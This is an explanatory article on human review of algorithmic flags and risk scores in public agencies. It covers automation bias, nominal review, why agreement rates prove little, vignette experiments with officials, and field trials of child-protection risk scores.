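# Frontline caseworkers and nominal human review in algorithmic public decisions

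## What a human reviewer of an algorithmic flag is supposed to do

Many public agencies use software to help make decisions about individual cases, such as which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, which benefit claims to check for fraud, and which jobseekers to send on a training course. They usually state that a caseworker makes the final decision. Here, "caseworker" means any public employee who decides individual cases or prepares the decisions, including call screeners, benefits officers and employment advisers. This arrangement is called "human oversight", "human review" or "human in the loop". It is meant to catch the software's mistakes and to leave room for circumstances that no rule foresaw.

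Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, traces the appeal of human oversight to an old dilemma in public administration. People want officials to treat like cases alike, which favours fixed rules, but also to respond to individual circumstances, which favours judgement. Software is supposed to provide the consistency and a caseworker the judgement, so requiring both looks like a sensible compromise. Green criticises such policies for creating a false sense of security. He warns that an agency adopts a faulty tool because a caseworker is there to correct it, and the caseworker then takes the blame for the tool's errors.

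### Flags, scores and decisions

A flag is a signal from software that a case needs attention, for example because of suspected fraud or high risk. It can come from a statistical model or from a simple rule, such as flagging any case where declared income differs from tax records by more than a set amount. A risk score is a number that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a specified outcome.

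The child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score of this kind, described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). For each child in a report, one model estimates the probability that the child will later enter care outside the home, and another estimates the probability that someone will report the family again. The software converts each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20, according to which twentieth of the range of predictions it falls in, and shows the call screener the highest number across all the children and both models. A 20 therefore means that at least one prediction lies in the top twentieth, not that harm is certain or that the caller's allegation is true. Both models predict events in the agency's own records, which are not quite the same thing as maltreatment.

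A score becomes a recommendation once the agency attaches a threshold to it. In Allegheny County, a report with a placement score of 18 or more is labeled "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who wants to close it without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval. A decision that goes against a score or flag's recommendation is called an override. Screeners in Allegheny County can override the label, but doing so takes more effort than following the recommendation.

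### Discretion under scarcity

The standard account of caseworkers' jobs, Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), predates these tools. It groups teachers, police officers, social workers and judges as "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. Discretion is the room that law and procedure leave a caseworker to judge an individual case. If a statute promises help to families in serious need, a caseworker has to decide whether a particular family qualifies. Lipsky argued that such decisions together are the policy that citizens actually get.

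Street-level bureaucrats have plenty of discretion, but Lipsky listed five conditions that usually make their work difficult: inadequate resources, demand that grows to meet any new supply, vague or conflicting goals, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who mostly cannot go elsewhere. A legal services lawyer of the period might represent 80 to 100 clients and actively work on a dozen of their cases. Staff cope by sorting people into types and rationing their attention, and a risk score does the sorting for them. If Lipsky is right about demand, the hours that software saves will not automatically go into careful review, because more cases may turn up to fill them.

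*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this scarcity mathematically. A caseworker follows a default recommendation for *T* periods and can override it at most *K* times, since places in housing run out and supervisors notice overrides. In each period the caseworker sees how much good an override would do and decides whether to use one. The best policy is to override only if the gain meets a threshold, which is the value of keeping the override for later. With two periods and one override, that value is the average gain on offer in the second period. If half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer 10 points on average, the threshold is 5, and a caseworker who sees a gain of 4 in the first period should let the worse recommendation stand. A hard cap on overrides is a simplification, but caseworkers in real offices can also have good reason to go along with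 a recommendation they believe to be wrong.

### From the counter to the system

Computers also changed how much discretion officials had. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied large agencies that settle thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and distinguished three types of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official judges each case and uses a computer at most to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through fixed electronic forms and decision trees, and much of the assessment is done by software. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the key staff are the people who design it.

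Decisions on Dutch student grants passed from officials to computers in stages. Officials once knew most of their applicants, sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing, and had wide discretion over the amounts. They were not always fair. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department, seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials, still formally responsible, merely pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law removed that step. Clerks then typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

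Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in automating decisions, since an expert system is not influenced by details such as whether someone arrived by car. But they also saw a new kind of arbitrariness when rigid software leaves out facts that ought to matter, and they noticed that discretion had moved to the designers, who choose how to turn vague legal terms into code. Their remedies included hardship clauses, which let citizens point to circumstances the program does not cover, and a guarantee that a staff member will look at someone's individual situation on request. They did not claim that teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Even in the large agencies, staff keep some discretion. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) observe in *Automated Discretion* that staff in legally complex fields can still influence a result through what they enter into the system.

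### Four places where a person may stand

"A human makes the final decision" can describe very different jobs. A caseworker may see a score when deciding each case, as the Allegheny screeners do, and weigh it against the caller's account and the case file.

In other agencies, staff check only the cases that software has flagged. The Dutch tax authority receives about 11 million returns a year. According to Zouridis and colleagues, computers decide about 90% of them, and fraud-risk rules flag the rest for an official to check.

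A third job is to handle exceptions, the cases an automatic system cannot settle. In 2014, computers made 77% of the initial decisions on Dutch child benefit. Civil servants made the rest, some because of a fraud flag and others because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the necessary information. The same office can therefore both review flags and handle exceptions.

Finally, a person may come in only on appeal, as in the student grants office after 1986.

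A reviewer's position in the process determines which errors they can catch. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Someone who checks flagged claims can clear an innocent claimant but never sees the fraud that the software missed. Someone who handles exceptions relies on the software to identify them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against counting on that. Its example is a welfare system that should alert a person when it receives conflicting income records or a case of undocumented hardship, but will do so only if its designers have built in a way to hand the case over. Appeals officers see only the people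 who complained, often after the money has stopped.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and nominal review

Even when the right case reaches the right person, that person may rely on the software too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite available information that it is wrong, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call a commission error, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an omission error. A benefits officer makes a commission error by stopping a payment because of a fraud flag when payslips in the file explain the discrepancy. The same officer makes an omission error by approving a contradictory claim because no flag appeared.

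Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore its recommendations, sometimes even when it predicts better than they do. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that a reviewer is checking cases carefully.

How a caseworker can review a flag depends on the kind of question involved. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, where some error is unavoidable. Casework involves both. Payslips can settle whether a claimant under-reported income last March, but nothing in a file can settle whether a child will be in care next year, so a screener who overrides a high score cannot prove at the time that the score is wrong.

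Nominal review, or rubber-stamping, is human sign-off that could not, or in practice did not, change the outcome. The Dutch grant officers with their button are a very clear example. The EDPS also uses "quasi-automation" for cases where people formally decide but in effect accept the system's output. The distinction matters legally. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated under UK data protection law.

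### Four conditions for meaningful review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, authority, time and incentive to reach a different decision. This list adapts one from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if they have what the paper calls causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know of the risk and the action), self-control (they can carry the action through) and fitting intentions (they want to do so).

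Information corresponds to epistemic access. A caseworker needs to know why the software flagged the case and needs some evidence beyond the data that produced the flag. Without that evidence, the caseworker can repeat the software's logic but can hardly test it.

A reviewer has authority only if they can change what the organisation does. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", where the stop button does not work or the workplace disregards whatever the reviewer does. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks agencies to include the power to override in the job description and to let staff halt an entire system without fear of reprisal.

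Time is the most practical part of self-control. Sterz and colleagues have in mind a person whose monitoring job is so dull that their attention wanders. A long queue of cases can have a similar effect. The EDPS checklist proposes capping the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other duties during review.

Incentive is the hardest condition to see from outside. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a public register of government algorithms, which describes a decision-support tool called Avola and stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that such an entry doesn't mention that caseworkers may be short of time, or that they may have to justify any departure from the recommendation in writing for quality-assurance staff to check. This was the participant's conjecture, not a measurement of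 working conditions. Still, where caseworkers must write a report only when they disagree, the rules favour agreement even though every caseworker is free to disagree.

Failing to meet any one of the four conditions can be enough to make review nominal. Meeting all four only allows the reviewer to decide differently from the software, and the reviewer's decision may be worse.

### Why an agreement rate proves little

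The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the algorithm's recommendation, is the easiest thing to count. If staff review 1,000 fraud flags and confirm 970, the agreement rate is 97%. What can be inferred about the reviewers from that rate depends almost entirely on how many of the flags were right, which the rate does not measure.

| Share of flags that are right | Right flags | Wrong flags | Wrong flags among the 970 confirmed |
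|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 970 | 30 | 0 to 30 |
| 60% | 600 | 400 | 370 to 400 |
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 770 to 800 |

The minimum in the last column is the number of confirmations minus the number of right flags. If only 200 flags are right, reviewers who confirmed 970 must have confirmed at least 770 wrong ones. If 97% are right, the reviewers may have rejected exactly the 30 wrong flags. But a clerk who rejected 30 files at random, without opening them, would also show an agreement rate of 97%, while letting through on average 29 of the 30 wrong flags.

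A low agreement rate is no more informative than a high one. Staff who confirm only 500 flags when 970 are right have rejected at least 470 correct ones. The rate also doesn't show what caseworkers think of the tool. They may agree because they are saving their overrides, as in the model by Pokharel and colleagues, or they may trust the score and still depart from it because predicted risk is only one of the things they must weigh.

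To judge the reviewers, someone has to establish separately which flags were right. The EDPS checklist therefore lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as different measures. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether staff notice them, and testing staff on cases without the software's advice. These methods don't find cases that the software should have flagged but did not, so an agency also needs a control sample of cases picked at random, whatever their score, which staff review alongside the flagged ones.

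### What each kind of evidence can answer

Few agencies provide all of these measurements, so the evidence on human review comes from several kinds of study, each incomplete in a different way.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with hypothetical cases | Does seeing the advice change an official's judgement? | Whether officials act the same way with real people and a full caseload |
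| Field trials, which compare real work with and without a tool, ideally by random assignment | Does the tool change decisions and what happens to people afterwards? | Why staff acted as they did |
| Override records | How often do staff depart from the recommendation, and in which cases? | Whether the departures were right |
| Observation and interviews | How do staff interpret a score, and how do they work around it? | How common the behaviour is elsewhere |
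| Statistical comparison of caseworkers with a rule | Would the rule have done better on a measured outcome? | What would really have happened under the choice nobody made |
| Casework files from advice organisations | What went wrong for particular people, and could staff fix it? | How many others had the same problem |
| Audits | Did the agency follow its procedures, and how often was the system wrong? | Whatever the agency failed to record |
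| Public inquiries | Who knew of a problem, and what did managers do about it? | How typical the failure was, since inquiries usually follow a scandal |

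## Experiments in which officials judge hypothetical cases

In a vignette experiment, participants read a short written case and make a decision about it. Researchers randomly assign them versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the advice comes from software or a colleague, so a clear difference between the groups' decisions must come from that detail. Records from a working office can rarely isolate the effect of a risk score on a caseworker's decision, because a family with a high score usually also has a worrying file.

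### Advice from software and advice from a person

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, members of the public assessed teachers after reading a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, so the experiment gave no evidence that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. The second experiment gave the same result.

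The experiments are evidence that people do not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert, but they do not show whether people defer too much to both. If 60% of each group had followed the contradicted prediction, for example, the difference between the groups would be zero, even though most participants would have followed doubtful advice.

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

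The third experiment repeated the design with civil servants, who also showed no automation bias. Unlike the members of the public, they showed no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but both the participants and the timing had changed since the second experiment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant. Some participants may also have guessed what the test was about, so it would be risky to conclude that civil servants are generally immune to these biases.

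### Police officers and their instincts

An official's prior beliefs can come from training and years on the job as well as from prejudice. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how Dutch police officers treat advice that contradicts such professional knowledge. Of about 400 officers who received the survey, 124 completed at least one of three cases (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), which gave 294 decisions. In each case, the officer had to choose one of two places from which to help close off the area around the crime. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

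The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would think right. The officers said that cash machine robbers almost always escape in fast cars by the highway, so only the post near the highway fitted their professional judgement. The researchers randomised which location the system recommended and whether a brief explanation came with it.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted their judgement, and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not trust AI blindly and follow it when it confirms what they already thought.

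The data support a weaker version of that conclusion. Officers rated even advice that did not fit their judgement above the middle of the trust scale. The researchers randomised whether advice fitted the officers' judgement, but not how much the officers trusted it, so the link between trust and following advice is only a barely significant correlation. By the paper's estimates, fit adds 0.38 points of trust, and each point of trust raises the odds of following the advice by a little over a quarter. Together, these effects would raise a follow rate of 60% to about 62%. Fit may also affect decisions other than through trust, but the paper's three hypotheses do not cover that.

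Selten and colleagues also see potential for officers to correct faulty recommendations. But they classified the recommended locations by whether they matched officers' instincts, not by where the suspect went, so an officer who rejected an unexpected location may have avoided a mistake or ignored useful information.

Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), so an effect as large as that of professional judgement remains possible. More trust would not necessarily be an improvement. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), another predictive policing experiment, retired police officers and lay people received explanations as text, visuals or both. The combination raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions,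 and no format helped participants match their trust to how trustworthy the system was.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased assistant

The participants in the largest of these experiments were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, not public officials (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The study came from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, and is relevant to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight partly to prevent discrimination.

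Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. For the hiring task, they had added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending task, they had received a sum of money, which tripled, and had decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

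A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that, despite the warning, participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased. Participants chose between two applicants, so random choices would have matched the advice half the time.

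Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the advantage for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic AI turned the advantage for women into a disadvantage and also disadvantaged Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design unit, concludes from these results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for this setting, since the professionals had been warned and could choose freely, yet still passed on some of the AI's bias.

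How far the result carries over to a benefits office is less clear. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Public employees are there to apply a statute rather than to make a company profitable, which might make them more willing to object to a biased recommendation, but the experiment has no data on that.

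### Suggestions from a chatbot

None of the experiments so far compared people's decisions with a verified right answer to each case, so they cannot show how often people caught a mistake. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison, using advice written by large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, where they helped people apply for public benefits. They were not government officers and did not approve or refuse claims. Many had to cover a dozen or more programmes.

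Each adviser answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, based on the kinds of error that auditors find in real cases. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. Two experts checked each answer. A control group of 31 advisers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each. The researchers selected right and wrong suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across advisers.

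On average the suggestions helped. The control group got 49% of the questions right, against 57% for advisers with the least accurate chatbots and 76% for those with the most accurate. Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage, however. The effect shows up in the 35 questions for which at least some advisers saw a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
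|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The first row matters most for human review. When given a wrong suggestion, most advisers wrongly answered questions that three quarters of their colleagues can answer unaided, which suggests that many did not check the advice against what they knew. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four such questions, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

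The same advisers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Advisers seem to have made both mistakes because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of suggestions however good the chatbot was.

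This looks like automation bias, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find, but the experiments measured different things. The Dutch studies compared an algorithm with a human expert. The Los Angeles study compared a suggestion with no suggestion, and its participants might have followed a colleague's wrong answer just as readily. The participants also differed, since police officers have firm views about how robbers escape, whereas only 4% of the advisers said they were very familiar with the material. Officials with weak prior beliefs have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer presented confidently, and the same may be true of a caseworker reviewing an unfamiliar type of claim.

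### When selective adherence looks like independent judgement

People can follow advice that matches their own inclinations more often than other advice without giving it more weight. Suppose police officers working alone would choose location A over location B 70% of the time, and a recommendation for either location makes them 10 percentage points more likely to choose it. Officers will then follow a recommendation for A 80% of the time and a recommendation for B 40% of the time, even though both recommendations had the same influence.

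Telling the two apart requires a group that gets no advice. Selten and colleagues had such a group but left it out of their analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. Gaudeul and colleagues included theirs. They had asked participants which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences predicted choices about equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. In that experiment, then, having an AI neither weakened nor amplified the influence of people's preferences.

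The distinction may matter little to the person who is flagged. A benefits officer might review 100 fraud flags, 50 of them against members of a group that the officer distrusts. In each half, 30 flags are correct. The officer confirms 45 flags against the distrusted group and 20 against other people. The officer has then agreed with 65% of the flags, and a manager who sees the 35 overrides might well conclude that the officer thinks independently. The officer might believe this too. Yet the officer has confirmed at least 15 wrong flags against the distrusted group and dismissed at least 10 correct flags against other people.

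Breaking down the overrides by group would reveal the imbalance, but would not prove its cause, since the files may differ in other ways. A vignette experiment avoids the problem by changing only the claimant's background. Researchers who study real cases need other evidence of how staff reason, such as the transcripts of child protection discussions that Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyse in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

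### What a hypothetical case leaves out

Researchers control the conditions in these experiments to isolate causes, but doing so removes much of the job. The Los Angeles advisers took a median of about 38 seconds per question, with or without a suggestion, and had no queue of clients waiting. Even so, 37% failed a check on whether they had read the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because they reasoned that advisers at work are distracted too. But being distracted during a survey is not much like having a full caseload. An officer with 60 files to clear by Friday might accept flags that the same officer would question in an experiment.

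These experiments also leave out managers. No supervisor asks participants to justify an override, and no auditor counts overrides. Researchers can write such pressures into a case, as in *Value alignment in the public sector*. *Value alignment in the public sector*, a survey experiment registered for May and June 2026, gives officials scenarios with bureaucratic, innovative or participatory management, though reading about a strict manager is different from having one. The consequences of a decision are also imaginary in most vignettes. No claimant lost benefits, and even the Joint Research Centre's professionals stood to lose only a few euros. An officer with a real claimant in the waiting room might be more careful, but might also be readier to confirm a flag for fear of being blamed for a missed fraud.

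Some of these omissions raise the follow rate and others lower it, so the rate in an experiment may be higher or lower than the rate in an office. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, similarly criticizes experiments that use online crowdworkers, who lack both the knowledge and the institutional setting of real decision-makers. Police officers and civil servants recruited for experiments have the knowledge, but they are still judging cases outside that setting.

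Most of these experiments also take place in a single sitting, so participants can't learn from experience how reliable the software is. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation. An officer who distrusts a new tool may stop checking its output after a year in which it makes no obvious mistake.

Participants in a vignette experiment also can't avoid the advice, because the researchers put it on the page, whereas staff at work may never open the tool. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) could observe that choice because they randomly assigned 1,559 working judges in Pakistan to receive an AI assistant with training tailored to it, the assistant with generic training, or generic training alone. Judges who got the assistant and the tailored training were more likely to adopt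 it.

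## Field trials of risk scores in child protection agencies

Several child protection agencies in the United States have run field trials of risk scores, mostly at the point where staff decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Some of these trials measure what happens to the children as well as whether staff change their decisions, since staff could follow a score more closely without making any child safer. In the trial with the best health data, children did better even though staff did not investigate more of those with high scores.

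### How the score is built

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a typical tool, which Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built for a large county in Colorado. The developers took about 500,000 records of children named in reports across the state from 2010 to 2014, and noted whether the authorities had removed each child from home within two years. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact about a child, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They started with several hundred facts about the child and household, excluding race, ethnicity and disability. To shorten the formula, they used LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. Most of the predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection.

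As in Allegheny County, the software converts each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20. A 20 marks the riskiest 5% of children, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register of economics experiments. The predicted chance of removal rises very unevenly with the score. In this county, it was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, it was 35% at a score of 20, according to Eiermann and colleagues, so the same score can mean different risks in different places.

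The developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's records. Allegheny County also used to predict further reports about the family, but later dropped that prediction. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score for further reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

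The Colorado model is moderately accurate. When it scores two children, only one of whom the authorities later removed from home, it gives the removed child the higher risk score about 76% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

The model does not use the allegation that has just come in. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even when a clear allegation of sexual abuse means that state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Staff know the allegation and could look up nearly everything the model uses. The score mainly saves them the work of piecing together a long family history in the few minutes they have for each report.

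### A score that staff were free to ignore

Grimon and Mills tested this tool in a randomised trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports and chose about 30% of them for investigation. After the caller's account was read out, one team member, usually the supervisor, looked the family up in the tool. The screen showed the children's scores for households in the treatment group but not for those in the control group. A child who appeared in a later report stayed in the same group.

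Managers encouraged teams to check the score, but teams did not have to and faced no penalty for leaving it out. Training before the trial had used examples to show why a score alone could not settle a case. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one, and probably looked at it more often, since some will have forgotten to make a note.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to track what happened to the children. They built a "harm index" from six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that proper care could have prevented. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Admissions with an injury fell by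 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13 (p = 0.068). The share of children investigated did not change.

These results are good but statistically fragile. Grimon and Mills had named the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. All six became less frequent, but none of the changes is significant at the 5% level. The most striking result is a 60% drop in the share of children who ended up in the worst 1% of the index, but they had not planned that analysis in advance either, and the worst 1% is only about 47 children.

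The estimate for injuries has also shrunk, from 32% in the abstract for an American Economic Association conference session, *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), to 29% in a 2025 draft and 21% now.

Some checks do support a real effect. For 11% of children in the treatment group, staff tried to see the score but the system was temporarily unavailable, and these children did no better than the control group. Hospital visits overall did not fall significantly, so families probably had not simply started to avoid hospitals.

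The evidence on race is much weaker. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had only 23. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong joint evidence that the tool had narrowed gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error. The estimated narrowing is still large, but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

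This study belongs to a research programme led by two of the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and the developers' centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. However, Grimon and Mills are economists who did not build the tool, and the developers had no access to the hospital records.

### Better decisions without more agreement

At every score, teams that could see the score were about as likely to investigate as teams that could not. If children did better because staff followed the score, investigations should have shifted towards children with high scores.

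Decisions can improve even if the agreement rate stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a team has 20 children with high scores and, without seeing the scores, investigates six of them, two of whom are in serious danger. When the team can see the scores, it again investigates six, but four of them are in serious danger. Its decisions match the score in 30% of these cases both times, but the second time it reaches two more children who need help.

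Grimon and Mills looked for this kind of improvement among children teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, and the agency did not investigate these children, so less harm among them means teams were better at recognising who was safe. In the 2025 draft, the children's harm index was 0.074 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although this difference too falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. When teams had the score, investigators also found existing injuries more often among the children they were sent to see.

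The agency can have sensible reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. The allegation may be minor, or the agency may already know the family well. It had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. A high risk of removal also doesn't mean that another visit is likely to help.

Teams with access to the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills infer that the score summed up the family's past, so teams could focus more on what had changed and on the rest of the household. Consistent with this, the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

 

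These word counts are only suggestive, however. Two standard methods of text analysis found no pattern in the notes, so the researchers chose word groups based on their theory of how the tool might work. They also cannot rule out that any reminder of a family's history would have had the same effect, whatever the score.

### What the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the result by ranking the children in the control group by score and assuming that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share as the teams did. They then compared these selections with the teams' actual decisions.

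| Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm assumed if the algorithm had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As observed |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | As observed |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | As observed, as if cancelling the investigation did no damage |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit, but never below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits |

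The third row is deliberately biased in the algorithm's favour, since some of those children presumably needed the visit. Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped, so for the fourth row Grimon and Mills tried a range of possible benefits, each time assuming the same benefit for every child.

In the 2025 draft, teams with the score did better than this best case for the algorithm as long as an investigation lowered harm by less than one standard deviation. Larger benefits are implausible, since even the gap between children in foster care and the rest was under half a standard deviation. But the difference was within the margin of error, so the exercise does not establish the paper's claim that people with the tool outperform the algorithm, though it also gives no reason to think that replacing the teams would have helped. The algorithm alone would also have investigated significantly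 more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did.

A milder alternative is to require an investigation for every score of 20, much as Allegheny County makes investigation the default for high scores. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the rule might have helped in that group. When teams could see the score, most of that excess harm disappeared (p = 0.071), and the rule would have increased investigations by about 20% for a fairly small gain.

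### Smaller effects in two other counties

Douglas County ran an earlier trial of a similar tool. It began in February 2019 and was due to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The county randomly assigned which screening teams would see the score, and Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman studied the results. The centre had built the tool, but its methodology report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), describes the trial as an independent evaluation.

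Grimon and Mills report slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. The county also randomised teams rather than families, so a control-group family that was reported again could be reviewed by a team with the score, which made long-term effects even harder to detect. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three researchers, describe the effects as unexpectedly modest. Their meeting transcripts suggest that this may be because staff tended to discount scores that they found uninformative or that conflicted with their own view.

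In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used a technical limitation to study the effects of a risk score that a county in the western United States introduced in December 2021. Screening teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. The paper reports that teams with access investigated fewer low-risk children and sent more cases to a less intrusive type of assessment. Decisions about high-risk children did not change. The effects were small and faded after the first months, even though staff consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned from the score or learned to disregard it.

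Vaithianathan, who leads the development of these tools, is a co-author, but the results do not make the tool look good. The data are a larger problem. The study covers about 130,000 observations, each a child named in a report, but its main analyses use between 6,845 and about 22,800 of them. The paper describes its method as a comparison of how mornings and afternoons changed after the tool was introduced. That requires knowing which sessions took place in the morning before the launch. The timestamps were too unreliable to show this, which made the comparison impossible, as the paper acknowledges in its list of limitations.

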